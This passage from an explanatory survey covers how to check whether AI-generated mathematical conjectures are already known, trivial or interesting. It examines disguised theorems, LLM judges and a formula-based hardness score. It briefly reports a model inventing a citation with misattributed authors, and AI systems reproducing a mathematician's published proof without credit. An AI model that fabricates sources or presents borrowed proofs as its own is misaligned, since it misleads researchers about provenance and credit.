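Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, treats problem 397 and this test problem as the same, and Feng and colleagues call them essentially identical. But the required ratio is 2012 in one problem and 1 in the other, and the connection is easier to make in one direction than in the other.

To get from Erdős's problem to the test, we can start with one solution, A = {1, 5, 252} and B = {251}. It works because x₁ = 2, x₅ = 252 and x₂₅₂/x₂₅₁ = 503/126, and 2·252·503/126 = 2012. For any k above 253, we can then add Aletheia's first set to A and its second set to B. The new indices are all larger than the old ones and multiply the ratio by 1, so this gives infinitely many solutions.

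A screener needs to reason in the other direction, from the published result to the new question. Dividing one solution of the test problem by another gives a ratio of 1, but any index that is in A for one solution and in B for the other then appears twice, which Erdős's wording forbids. The test problem's statement alone therefore doesn't obviously settle problem 397. A proof that builds its examples from blocks with ratio 1 settles it if the blocks use ever larger indices. The reviewer should cite such a proof and not just the test problem.

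Competition archives are the place to look for a conjecture with an elementary statement and a short proof. Searches should omit any particular constant, since the 2012 here is presumably just the year of the test. One forum user called the problem "too easy".

The question had also appeared on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematics. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, a page in its collection of conjectures in Lean, notes that Elkies had replied there with another construction. Bloom believes this construction also gives infinitely many solutions, but whether it does was unclear when the page was written.

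### When the known theorem is more general

Problem 515 concerns an entire function f, which is a function given by a power series that converges everywhere in the complex plane. If f is not a polynomial, is there a path to infinity along which |f|^(−λ) has a finite integral for every λ > 0? The 1984 paper that answers this deals with subharmonic functions F, whose value at the centre of a circle is at most their average around it. (Bubeck and colleagues give this inequality the wrong way round.) The connection takes three steps:

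1. The function log |f| is subharmonic whenever f is entire, and so is F = λ log |f|.
2. Then e^(−F) = |f|^(−λ), which is the quantity in Erdős's question.
3. Where f is zero, log |f| is minus infinity, so the theorem applies only if its definition of "subharmonic" allows that value.

The match could have failed at the third step. GPT-5 pointed to the passages that show which definition the paper uses, and later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27. A reviewer should also confirm that a single path works for every λ, as the question requires.

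To catch a disguise like this, the screener can list the larger classes that the conjecture's objects belong to and search for theorems about each class. For example, "the logarithm of an entire function is subharmonic", so the screener would search for theorems about subharmonic functions. Comparing text is unlikely to help, because the most recognisable part of problem 515 is its integral, which is written differently in the theorem.

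Sometimes the known theorem has a stronger conclusion. For problem 750, the question is whether a graph that needs infinitely many colours can have an independent set of nearly m/2 vertices among any m of its vertices. GPT-5 found a theorem giving such a graph in which any m vertices contain a two-colourable part of at least (1 − ε)m vertices. The larger colour class of that part is an independent set of at least (1 − ε)m/2 vertices. The result was only partial progress, but a step as small as taking the larger colour class could easily separate a generated conjecture from the theorem that proves it.

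The stronger result may be in a later version of the same paper. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on gradient descent, a method that repeatedly steps downhill to minimise a function. The paper proved that the curve of function values is convex for step sizes up to 1/L, where L limits how fast the slope can change. The model raised the limit to 1.5/L with a correct proof, but the second version had already reached 1.75/L, which is the best possible. Bubeck was testing the model deliberately and checked that it had not searched the web. In a real screen, someone who compared the result only with the first version would have called it new. Checking the latest version of each close match takes little time.

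### Another field, another name

Nikita Zhivotovskiy and his co-authors proved a theorem about what they called ratio covers. A set A is an α-ratio cover of a set K if, for every point x in K, there is a point a in A such that each coordinate of x is at most α times the same coordinate of a. For example, (2, 3) covers (4, 4) when α = 2, because 4 ≤ 4 and 4 ≤ 6.

When asked for similar results, GPT-5 named a 2000 paper by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis on optimisation with several competing goals. They look for a short list of solutions that contains, for every possible solution, one that is nearly as good or better on every goal. The definitions match if each coordinate is treated as a goal and α is written as 1 + ε. Bubeck and colleagues remark that the reference seems so unrelated at first sight that a reader could mistake it for a hallucination.

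The theorems still differ. In the 2000 paper, the length of the list depends on the range of the coordinates. Zhivotovskiy's theorem assumes that K is convex, fixes α at 32, and gives a cover whose size does not depend on the range. A reviewer should therefore record "known definition" and compare the theorems separately.

The best check for this disguise is to write out the definition without special terms and then ask which fields use it. Even a faulty answer can help find the source. When Timothy Gowers asked GPT-5 Pro for a source, it invented a paper and attributed it to someone who had written on closely related topics. When he complained, it cited a real paper, with the wrong authors, that seemed to contain exactly the result he wanted.

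An older example comes from Colton's program HR, which in the late 1990s defined a number as "refactorable" if the number of its divisors is itself a divisor. The number 12 qualifies because it has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12) and 6 divides 12. Colton wrote a paper on these numbers in 1999 and presented them as a machine invention. Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already studied them in 1990 under the name "tau numbers", after a common symbol for the number of divisors, and had proved that they have density zero, meaning that almost no numbers are refactorable. HR had produced the definition without copying it, but a conjecture about this density would have repeated the 1990 result.

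No search for the word "refactorable" could have found the 1990 paper. Searching by the numbers themselves avoids this problem, because any definition of them gives 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24 and so on. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which people can search by a sequence's first few terms, now lists both names. The reviewer still has to compare the definitions after finding a match, since different sequences can start the same way. For example, if n points on a circle are joined by all possible chords, the largest number of regions matches the powers of 2 for n up to 5 (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), but is 31 for n = 6.

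### Formulas and canonical forms

Somani used ChatGPT to find an answer to problem 397 too. Google DeepMind's page gives the family as follows, for a ≥ 2 and c = 8a² + 8a + 1:

- a, 2a + 2 and c
- a + 1, 2a and c + 1

It looks different from Aletheia's family, but substituting k = a + 1 into Aletheia's formulas gives these two sets in the opposite order. A program could have spotted this by calling the smallest index in each family a, writing the other indices in terms of a, and putting the set that contains a first.

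Such a convention is a canonical form, a standard way of writing expressions in which two expressions are equivalent exactly when their standard versions are identical. For polynomials, the expanded form is canonical. For example, (x + 1)² − 1 and x(x + 2) both expand to x² + 2x, and polynomials with different expansions are never equal for all x. Where a canonical form exists, comparing standard versions proves whether two expressions are equivalent, without a similarity threshold or a judge.

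No program can compute a canonical form for all mathematical statements. If one could, it would identify the statements equivalent to 0 = 0, which are the provable ones. Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide provability in general.

The Ramanujan Machine, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2021, searches numerically for continued fractions that equal constants such as e and π. In 2019, the mathematician Frank Calegari objected that its early formulas were already known or followed easily from classical ones. The developers describe the output as a mixture of known and new formulas.

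The formula for e in the table is of the type that the program searches for, and it is the ordinary series in disguise. Cutting the fraction off after one, two and three terms gives 3, 11/4 and 49/18. Stopping the series at 1/m! and adding 1/(m·m!) gives the same values:

- m = 1: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3
- m = 2: 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 11/4
- m = 3: 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/18 = 49/18

A short induction shows that the pattern continues for every m, and the added term shrinks to zero, so the fraction equals e. Under the ten-line rule, this formula would count as trivial for a reader who knows the series and the usual recurrence for continued fractions. Much of the dispute depends on how long a derivation may be before the result counts as new, and a fixed limit would let people settle it for each formula.

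*From Euler to AI*, published in 2025 by the group behind the Ramanujan Machine, takes the comparison further by converting published formulas for π into recurrences in a standard form and searching for transformations between them. The method connects many formulas that had looked unrelated, including classical ones and some found by the Ramanujan Machine. A transformation proves that two formulas are related. If the search finds none, they may still be related in a way it doesn't cover.

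### New theorems with borrowed proofs

A statement can be new even when its proof is a disguised version of an old one. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions the contributors had never published. The three systems that solved Problem 2, contributed by the geometer Richard Schwartz, all adapted his published proof of an analogous problem. Several solutions followed his earlier paper line by line without citing it, using its terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even its labels B, T, D and H. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author who submitted this would have been accused of plagiarism.

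The finding concerns one problem in June 2026, so it doesn't show how often this happens, and newer systems may cite better. GPT-5 had done something similar when it gave Alon's proof to Guruswami and Gopalan without naming him. In that case, though, the theorem was already public too.

The organisers had screened their candidates by letting several language models try each one for up to 30 minutes. They dropped one because the answer reduced immediately to a published result, and another because a model found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. They kept Problem 2 because none of the models solved it. A search for the statement would also have correctly cleared it, since Schwartz had not published that theorem.

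A search for the proof's unusual terms could have exposed the borrowing, since "T-patterns" and "bends" together would probably lead to the earlier paper. Detecting a translation that also changed the vocabulary would take a reader who knows the original.

AViD can also compare two Lean proofs, which might catch some of these cases. It lists the library facts that each proof uses, removes very common ones, and defines the distance between the proofs as the share of the combined list that only one of them uses. If two proofs use four facts each and share three, the combined list has five facts and the distance is 2/5. But a proof moved to a different kind of object may use facts with different names, so it could look new. Porto did not run this comparison on the withdrawn papers because AViD had translated only their statements.

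### Testing recognition directly

None of these cases shows how often a language model recognises a disguised theorem, because people generally hear about a disguise only after someone has seen through it. The 111 queries that mathematicians wrote from memory to test TheoremSearch were a start, but the mathematicians had no reason to hide what they were describing. Kasaura and colleagues hid the names of the three topological properties from o3, but they measured whether the model could prove theorems about those properties, not whether it recognised the theorems.

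A direct test could start with 100 published theorems whose sources are all available online. Specialists would write several versions of each one:

- the original wording
- the same statement with invented names for its objects
- an equivalent statement, such as the "largest set that avoids" version of a "smallest number that forces" theorem
- a special case
- the statement in another field's vocabulary

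A second specialist would check that each version can be derived from the original in at most ten lines. Each model would see only one version of a theorem per session, so that an easy version couldn't help it recognize a hard one. The model would have to name a source and explain the connection, because "this is known" alone could be a lucky guess.

The test also needs decoys. For each theorem, the specialists would change a hypothesis or a constant so that the source no longer settles the statement. Without them, a model that labeled every statement as known would get a perfect score.

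Testing the model on every version with and without web search would separate what it learned in training from what it can find by searching. Suppose a model with search identifies the source for 80 of the 100 original statements, but for only 40 when the same statements are rewritten in another field's vocabulary. The rewording alone would then have halved the number of sources identified, even though all of them were available through search.

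## Asking language models to judge triviality, novelty and interest

Once a search has returned some candidate theorems, many automated screens leave the last decision to a model judge. The prompts often run several questions together. A screener should ask them separately, because they differ in what could confirm the answer:

| Question | What confirms "yes" | What confirms "no" |
|---|---|---|
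| Is this statement equivalent to that one? | A short derivation in each direction | Rarely anything short of an expert's reading |
| Is it easy? | A derivation of at most ten lines | Nothing, since a short proof may exist that nobody has found |
| Is it known? | A source from before the cut-off date | Nothing, since the source may be in no index |
| Is it interesting? | Only people's opinions | Only people's opinions |

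*COMPOSE* (2026) generates theorems that future papers might state. Its judge gives a novelty score that favors non-obvious ideas over "simple restatements", so the score combines two questions, how easy a statement is and whether it is already known. The judge receives the generated text and context from the input paper, so it can detect a restatement of that paper, but it can rely only on its training to recognize theorems published elsewhere.

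Language models seem to judge better when asked narrower questions. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) compared one general judge with five specialised ones on 80 human-labelled solutions. The general judge agreed poorly with the labels. The specialised judges reached an F1 score of 0.93 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), though on development examples, which can inflate scores. They checked proofs, not novelty. *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) found a related problem when GPT-4.1 graded translations into formal languages. The model often confused errors of logic with errors about the mathematical objects, because the two criteria overlap.

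### Is it the same theorem?

Language-model judges do best when two statements nearly coincide. In *Formal-Informal Mathematical Alignment through and beyond Human Annotations*, Gießing, Satpute and colleagues (2026) looked in Mathlib for formal versions of statements from the Stacks Project, an online textbook of algebraic geometry. A search engine proposed a Lean theorem for each statement, and the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B labelled the pair, for example as an exact match, equivalent, a generalisation or no match. The researchers checked 108 pairs labelled as exact matches, from sections of the textbook that Mathlib's contributors had never linked to the library, and found that 103 (95%) were correct.

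That figure measures precision. Missed matches matter more in a screen, because a known statement passes as new when its match is missed. On statements that contributors had linked to Mathlib, the model answered "no match" for 113 pairs, about a fifth of which were pairs the contributors had linked.

The labels "equivalent" and "generalisation" were also less reliable, agreeing with the contributors' links in 64% of 28 cases and 58% of 48 cases respectively. These figures may understate the model's accuracy, because the scoring accepted only the linked theorem, and a textbook lemma can have several formal counterparts. For instance, one lemma gives an inequality for the dimension of a ring and a condition for equality. The contributors had linked the theorem about equality, while the search engine found the one about the inequality. The researchers reread 16 exact matches that the scoring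 had marked wrong and found that the model was right about 14. They report no such rereading for "equivalent" and "generalisation", the labels a screener would need to detect a disguised restatement.

Gießing and colleagues also ran the judge ten times on each pair. When at least two runs returned "exact match", the label agreed with the contributors' links 68% of the time. When all ten did, agreement rose to 93%, but only 27 of the 113 pairs remained. For generalisations, the same change raised agreement from 55% to 68%. Repeated runs therefore help with random errors, but they can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

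### Is it easy or known?

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a large filter of this kind. Its dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026. People wrote these conjectures, but the filtering problem is much the same as for generated ones. GPT-5 Mini reads each conjecture with the 20 lines before and after it, and labels it open, not open or uncertain. "Not open" covers statements already proved or refuted, solved special cases of a broader conjecture, conjectures quoted only as background, and immediate consequences of known results. In the snapshot of 21 June 2026, the model labelled 3,030 of 3,738 conjectures open, 689 not open and 19 uncertain.

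Forty lines of context can show that a paper states a conjecture only to announce its proof, but not that someone proved it in another journal, unless the paper mentions that proof.

Jenne and colleagues dropped 769 conjectures from papers outside their intended selection and gave the other 2,261 to a stronger model, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 rejected 337 (15%) that GPT-5 Mini had passed. No expert settled these disagreements, so some of the 337 may be open.

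The researchers then drew 200 conjectures at random from the rest and had newer GPT models try to prove or refute them. Nine of the resulting proofs were of conjectures that a later preprint had settled, and others followed almost immediately from existing results. Some of the nine may still have been open when the filters ran, so they may not all be errors by the judges. But the models could search the web in their first attempt at each conjecture, making a median of 40 queries, and they found papers that the filtering had not accounted for.

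### Grading the novelty of one's own work

The same study used models to grade novelty, though of counterexamples and not of conjectures. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 of the 200 conjectures, over three rounds of attempts. A new instance of the model that had found a counterexample then checked whether it was correct, and another prompt asked for one of four grades:

- **Off-the-shelf:** a specialist would have it on a standard list of things to try.
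- **Standard construction:** the usual methods of the field produce it from off-the-shelf examples.
- **Nontrivial modification:** the ingredients are known, but the choice or combination isn't obvious.
- **Genuinely novel:** it does not reduce to known ingredients.

The grader could search the web. It had to name the standard examples the object resembled and state whether the conjecture's authors might have meant to exclude the case.

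About 60% of the verified counterexamples from the first two rounds were classified as off-the-shelf, and the rest as standard constructions. Some were as simple as the cycle on five vertices or the group with one element. One was a graph with a single vertex, which suggests that the conjecture was missing a hypothesis more than that its idea was false. In the third round, five of six were nontrivial modifications.

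A low grade of this sort is useful because a reader can check the reason for it, such as the grader's claim that the object is the five-cycle. A high grade means only that the grader neither knew of nor found anything similar. In a new session, the grader can't see the solver's earlier reasoning, but both have the same training and so may have the same gaps. Jenne and colleagues acknowledge that the two may make the same mathematical errors, and they did not have experts verify the solutions.

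The better grades in the third round are hard to interpret for other reasons too. The conjectures in that round had survived two earlier attempts, so most of the easy counterexamples had already been found. The solver was also a different model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, and so was the grader, which may grade more generously. Giving all the counterexamples to one grader in random order would help separate these explanations. Specialists would still have to grade a sample to show whether the grades match the scale's descriptions.

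### Is it interesting?

No proof can settle whether a statement is interesting, so researchers compare models' judgments with people's. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 crowdworkers with college mathematics to rate ten problems each for interest and difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 100. The problems came from a set of 18: eight from American school contests, a rewritten version of each, and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" They also asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad to rate four past olympiad problems each and give reasons.

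Twelve models from five families also rated the problems, in most cases 20 times each. On the crowdworkers' set, the squared correlation (R²) between each model's average ratings and the human averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, where 1 would mean that one set of averages predicts the other perfectly. The R² between two random halves of the crowdworkers was 0.72.

The best model did not outdo people, although its correlation of 0.78 is higher than the human figure of 0.72. The human figure uses averages from half the group, which are noisier than averages from the whole group, and this noise lowers it. The sum 28 + 13 probably inflates every model's correlation too, since one problem that nearly everyone finds dull can raise a correlation across only 18 problems.

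Averages also hide disagreement. If half the readers rate a problem 20 and the other half 80, a model that always answers 50 matches the average exactly but matches no reader's rating. Mishra and colleagues compared sets of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which ratings must move to turn one set into the other. In this example it is 30. Two halves of the crowdworkers were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B, a small model, came closest to the human ratings at 12.4, while GPT-5 was at 21.2 and o3 at 21.9. Pooling the ratings of four models, including o3 and Mistral 7B, reduced the distance to 9.1, about the same as between the two halves of the crowdworkers.

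For most of the models, ratings of interest closely followed ratings of difficulty. R² between the two ratings was at least 0.9 for the reasoning models and above 0.8 for all but two of the others, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual crowdworkers. Part of this gap may come from noise, because each person rates a problem once, whereas a model's ratings can be averaged over repeated runs. Still, the olympiad competitors' most common reasons for finding a problem interesting included an elegant statement and a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques. A judge that equates interest with difficulty would give such problems lower ratings.

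Agreement was much weaker on model-written problems, which are closer to a generator's output. Thirty new crowdworkers rated a selection of these after the researchers removed the invalid ones. The best judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.336 with theirs (R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). The sample was small, so this doesn't prove that models can't do the task, but it gives no good reason to rely on them.

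Human ratings also need some care. One of the highest-rated problems, with an average of 75, includes the equations d = −2w + 17 and 2d − 6w − 6 = 0, and asks for the remainder when d is divided by another unknown, i. As printed, the equations give d = 11.4 and i = 3, so asking for a remainder makes no ordinary sense. The researchers' check for invalid problems missed this one.

### What mathematicians single out

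Contest problems are very different from research conjectures, and none of these raters took part as research mathematicians. Gangloff avoids ratings and treats a theorem as interesting if mathematicians have singled it out. The study counts the main results that Mathlib's contributors list for each file, theorems on curated lists such as Freek Wiedijk's "100 theorems", and theorems with names. People made these choices for their own purposes rather than to answer a survey. Gangloff concedes that the choices also reflect teaching habits, priority and the fame of authors.

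The judge in this study, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, saw each Lean statement with the theorem's name hidden. It gave a score from 0 for "a routine technical lemma" to 9 for "a famous landmark theorem". The alternative predictor was Gangloff's combination of statement and proof features. The table shows how often each ranked a singled-out theorem above another one from the same field, where guessing would give 50%:

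| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable features | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Judge, statement only | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Both together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

The features used information from the proofs, which gave them an advantage over the judge. When the judge also saw the proofs, on a subset of about 24,000 theorems, it roughly tied with the features on main results and named theorems and led by 4.5 percentage points on curated lists.

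A judge may do well on such a test by recalling how famous a result became. Hiding the name doesn't prevent this, since many people would recognise Fermat's Last Theorem from its equation alone, and the top of the scale is explicitly about fame. Gangloff raises this worry and tests part of it on 1,418 papers posted after the judge's release. The judge had to pick out the results that the authors had stated in their introductions. It ranked 70.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.4% for papers from 2010 to 2018, so it evidently doesn't need to have seen a paper in training to do this.

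Gangloff concludes that the judge's lead on curated lists comes from knowing the canon, meaning the results that people teach and list as landmarks. Newly generated conjectures aren't in the canon, so that lead probably won't carry over to screening them.

Choosing between close variants, a common task with generated output, was harder. Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions and generalisations of theorems that mathematicians had singled out, and kept those that a prover could prove. When the judge ranked each original against its variants, it put the original first in 45% of the groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. It was better than chance at picking the version people prefer, but it would often keep the wrong one.

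### Three errors to look for

The clearest evidence that models recognise wording instead of content comes from the embedding models behind search engines. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark where the right answer is a heavily reworded version of a problem and the wrong answers include small edits that change the problem. None of the public models tested ranked the right answer first for more than 1% of the queries, because the edited versions looked more similar to the original.

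A judge may do better because it reads both statements together, but it can make the same kind of mistake. Three of the five wrong "exact matches" that Gießing and colleagues found were of this type. The textbook statement extended a theorem about schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, to a more general kind of object, and the judge matched it with the theorem about schemes. The judge correctly rejected more than 300 similar pairs, so the error was rare. Few tests have checked whether judges make the opposite error, missing a restatement because its wording has changed completely.

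A language model without a search tool may mistake an unfamiliar statement for a new one, because it has little other evidence of novelty when the statement isn't famous. The 337 conjectures that GPT-5 Mini passed and GPT-5.4 rejected are consistent with this error, but nobody has shown that unfamiliarity was the cause. A direct test would take known theorems of similar difficulty, half famous and half obscure, and compare how often a model calls each kind new.

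Language models may judge trivial statements too leniently when they are fluently written, which is plausible but untested. Habibullah and colleagues had one language model write problem pairs in the style of the benchmark and another judge them, and the judge kept 95.8%. A judge from a different company later accepted only 86% of the supposedly equivalent versions. So judges differ in strictness, and a judge that keeps nearly everything does little screening. Without expert labels, it is unclear which of the two was right, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of fluency. Someone could test that effect by giving a judge the same trivial statement in plain and in polished prose, or by comparing its scores for 1 + 1 = 2 and for the decorated identity with the Gamma and zeta functions.

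### A judging protocol

The protocol below uses the labelling rule from earlier, with its ten-line limit and cut-off date.

1. **Clean the statement.** Define every term. Remove the generator's name and any claim that the statement is new or important.
2. **Show the judge the candidates from the literature search.** Give each one in full, with its definitions. Two of the errors in the Stacks Project study came from Lean code that had been cut short, and disappeared when the judge saw all of it. Mix in some decoys, which are real theorems on the same topic that don't settle the conjecture.
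3. **Ask one narrow question at a time.** For each candidate, ask whether it implies the conjecture, whether the conjecture implies it, both or neither, and allow "cannot tell". Then ask separately for a short proof from standard facts, and for any other source. Don't ask whether the statement is new, because no answer to that can be checked.
4. **Demand evidence.** A "yes" must come with a derivation of at most ten lines or an exact citation, including the theorem number. Ignore any "yes" that has neither.
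5. **Check the evidence.** A person or a proof assistant goes through the derivation and confirms that it uses the candidate. For a citation, a person opens the source and compares the hypotheses, the conclusion and the date. If the evidence fails, the statement goes back to having no label. It doesn't become new.
6. **Repeat with a model from another developer,** in a fresh session.
7. **Compare with blind expert labels.** Specialists label a random sample without seeing the judge's answers. The sample must include statements for which the judge found nothing, since these are where missed matches would be. Two specialists should label each statement, because their own disagreements show how much agreement to expect from a judge.

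One example is the conjecture that α ≤ μ in every regular graph with at least one edge. If the search routine supplies the more general theorem δα ≤ Δμ, the judge should answer that the theorem implies the conjecture. The theorem α ≤ n − μ would make a good decoy. The judge might wrongly derive the conjecture from it by assuming that every regular graph has a perfect matching, which would give n = 2μ and therefore α ≤ μ. A triangle is regular but has no perfect matching. It has n = 3 and μ = 1, so the theorem gives only α ≤ 2. Someone who read only the verdict, instead of checking the derivation line by line, would miss this error and delete the conjecture for a bad reason.

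How to combine judges' answers depends on whether someone checks them afterwards. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, accepts a translation only after four favourable verdicts, with two judges each comparing it once with a formal version of the theorem and once with the original text. Unanimity makes sense there because a wrong acceptance does serious harm and no prover can decide whether a translation is faithful. In the protocol above, somebody checks every derivation and citation, so one valid derivation or citation from either judge should be enough. Requiring both judges to find it would only cause more missed matches.

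A screener shouldn't delete statements based on language models' ratings of interest, because those ratings agreed only weakly with people's ratings on model-written problems. The screener can use them to choose which of the remaining statements a specialist reads first, preferably pooling ratings from several models and including some low-rated statements at random. If the specialist likes the low-rated statements as much as the others, the ratings aren't helping.

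## Scoring non-triviality with a formula

A formula for non-triviality would be cheaper than a specialist, and people could inspect how it reaches its answer, which is difficult with a language model's rating. In June 2026, Madhuparna Das proposed one in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* and applied it to the 78 HypothesiX conjectures about primes. Das wanted to quantify part of the Birch test, which the mathematician Bryan Birch proposed for machine discoveries. A discovery passes if it was made without human help, has a concrete mathematical structure, and is important enough to start new research.

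### Distance from 18 famous conjectures

Das took 18 well-known problems about primes and rated each from 1 to 10 on six features. One of the problems is the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which says roughly that primes spread evenly among the possible remainders, on average over many divisors. The last column gives the program's estimates for a generated conjecture about twin primes.

| Feature | Elliott–Halberstam, rated by hand | Lowest rating among the 18 | Generated conjecture, estimated |
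|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁: equivalent forms or strong consequences | 8 | 4 | 8.01 |
| θ₂: strength of the axioms and methods a proof needs | 8 | 5 | 8.16 |
| θ₃: related results in the literature | 7 | 4 | 7.00 |
| θ₄: ease of checking bounded cases | 5 | 3 | 5.10 |
| θ₅: results that assume it | 7 | 3 | 6.07 |
| θ₆: reductions to hard problems | 6 | 2 | 5.98 |

Let θ be a conjecture's list of six ratings and μ the average list. The covariance matrix Σ records how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a conjecture from the average is

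d²(θ) = (θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ).

With a single feature, this is the square of the number of standard deviations from the average. For example, if the average is 7 and the standard deviation is 2, a rating of 10 gives (3/2)² = 2.25.

The score Υ of a reference conjecture is the share of the other 17 whose distance from the average is no larger than its own. The Riemann Hypothesis, rated 10 on everything, is farthest away and scores 1. Chowla's conjecture, on whether numbers with an even or odd number of prime factors follow any pattern, is closest and scores 0. Das describes Chowla's conjecture as harder and deeper than the Riemann Hypothesis, and warns that a score near zero does not mean a statement is trivial.

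A high score doesn't show that a conjecture is hard either, because the distance ignores direction. The Bateman–Horn conjecture is above average on all six features and scores 0.53. A conjecture below average by the same amounts would get the same score. Legendre's conjecture, that there is always a prime between consecutive squares, scores 0.94, second only to the Riemann Hypothesis, though its rating for the strength a proof needs is 5, tied for the lowest of the 18.

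A newly generated statement has no literature, so nobody can count the results that assume it. The program estimates its features as a weighted average of the 18 lists:

θ̂ = w₁θ⁽¹⁾ + … + w₁₈θ⁽¹⁸⁾, with wᵢ proportional to exp(similarityᵢ/0.01).

The first estimate uses only text similarity. The program then repeats the calculation with a mixture of text and estimated features, in which the features count for more. It divides similarity by 0.01, so a conjecture that leads another by 0.05 in similarity gets about 148 times the weight. The new statement therefore gets nearly the same ratings as the famous conjecture it most resembles.

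Das points out that the method will underrate a conjecture that is more extreme than the 18. The method also overrates easy statements, because an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. Even 2 + 2 = 4 would get at least 5 for the strength its proof needs and at least 2 for reductions to hard problems.

The printed ratings may also contain mistakes. Granville's refinement of Cramér's conjecture and the second Hardy–Littlewood conjecture are rated 8 and 6 on θ₂ and the same on everything else, yet their distances are identical to four decimal places. The program probably used 8 for both, since it gave 8.01 to a generated statement that closely resembled the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture.

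### A false conjecture about twin primes

Das's main example is the false upper bound on twin primes described earlier, B_Q(x) + 2 for x ≥ 7, where Q is a multiple of 6 with no repeated prime factor. In symbols,

B_Q(x) = sum of min(π(x; Q, r), π(x; Q, r + 2)),

where π(x; Q, a) is the number of primes up to x that leave remainder a on division by Q, and r runs over the remainders for which neither r nor r + 2 shares a factor with Q.

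For Q = 30 and x = 50, the possible values of r are 11, 17 and 29:

- Two primes leave remainder 11 (11 and 41) and two leave 13 (13 and 43), so the smaller count is 2.
- Two leave remainder 17 (17 and 47) and one leaves 19 (19 itself), so the smaller count is 1.
- One leaves remainder 29 (29 itself) and one leaves 1 (31), so the smaller count is 1.

This gives B₃₀(50) = 4 and a bound of 6. There are exactly six twin pairs up to 50. The 2 added to B₃₀(50) accounts for (3, 5) and (5, 7), which B₃₀ does not count because 3 and 5 divide 30.

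The program put this conjecture at a squared distance of 3.71 from the average, between the twin prime conjecture at 2.84 and the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture at 4.59. (Das quotes 4.42, which the paper's list gives for a generalised version.) Das takes this as a sign that the formula recovered the real content of the statement, which concerns twin primes and remainders. But conjectures at similar distances from the average can still be far from each other, so this ordering doesn't show that their content is related.

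Besides the counterexample given earlier (Q = 2310 and x = 13), the conjecture fails for a general reason that is not in Das's paper. Let Q be the product of all primes up to x. Every prime up to x then divides Q, so B_Q(x) = 0, and the conjecture would allow at most two twin pairs up to x. Replacing 2 with a larger fixed number helps only if there are finitely many twin primes. Das writes that the conjecture is likely to hold, given the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture on patterns of primes. But the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture predicts infinitely many twin primes, so it implies that every fixed number fails.

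Das tested the inequality for Q = 30 and Q = 210, with x up to a million. If the program counted only pairs with both members up to x, these tests could not have found a counterexample, because the only twin pairs with a member dividing 30 or 210 are (3, 5) and (5, 7), and the extra 2 covers them. With that count, the smallest Q that fails is 330, again at x = 13. Das's printed definition requires only the smaller member of a pair to be at most x. Under that definition, the conjecture fails for Q = 30 and x = 11, because the pair (11, 13) counts while B₃₀(11) is 0.

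Testing larger values of x would not have helped. At x = 1,000,000 there are 8,169 twin pairs, while B₃₀ is roughly 29,000. For any fixed Q the gap keeps growing, so the bound can fail only when x is small compared with Q.

To repair the conjecture, let T be the number of twin pairs with a member that divides Q, and replace 2 by T + 1. The new statement follows by counting:

1. Set aside the T pairs with a member that divides Q.
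2. Set aside the pair, if there is one, whose smaller member is at most x and whose larger member is above x. There can be only one, because the smaller member is one of the last two whole numbers up to x, and one of those is even.
3. In every remaining pair, both primes are at most x and neither divides Q. If the smaller one leaves remainder r, then r is one of the values in the sum for B_Q(x).
4. For each r, the number of remaining pairs is at most the number of primes with remainder r, and also at most the number with remainder r + 2. It is therefore at most the smaller of the two.
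5. Adding over all r gives at most B_Q(x) remaining pairs, and so at most B_Q(x) + T + 1 pairs in total.

For Q = 2310 and x = 13, T is 3 and the bound is 4, so the bound holds. Das suspected that the constant might be too small for larger Q, and proved a weaker result by a similar count. But Das also called the original conjecture almost as difficult as the parity problem, a famous obstacle in the study of primes.

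The repaired statement is trivial under the ten-line rule. It differs from the original only in the constant, so its estimated features would presumably be almost the same, although nobody has run the program on it. A score carried over from similarly worded statements can therefore make a false or trivial statement look deep.

The generated statements that Das proved also show the problem. For example, replacing Q with a multiple of Q never increases B_Q. The proof is short because the replacement splits each remainder class into smaller ones, and a sum of minimums is never more than the minimum of the sums. Yet the program estimated θ₂ at 8.75 for this statement and 8.16 for the conjecture that Das considers beyond current methods.

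Another proved statement is that multiplying Q by a new prime of at least 5 lowers B_Q by at least 1 once x is large enough. The program gives it a score of 0 when comparing it with the 18 famous conjectures, but the highest score of all 78 when comparing it with the other generated conjectures.

### Scoring the steps of a proof

*Proof Perplexity*, which Das and Banerjee published in October 2026, scores proofs instead of statements. It combines the measure described earlier, how easily a prover can recover each step, with how closely the step resembles what is already in Mathlib. The calculation has four parts:

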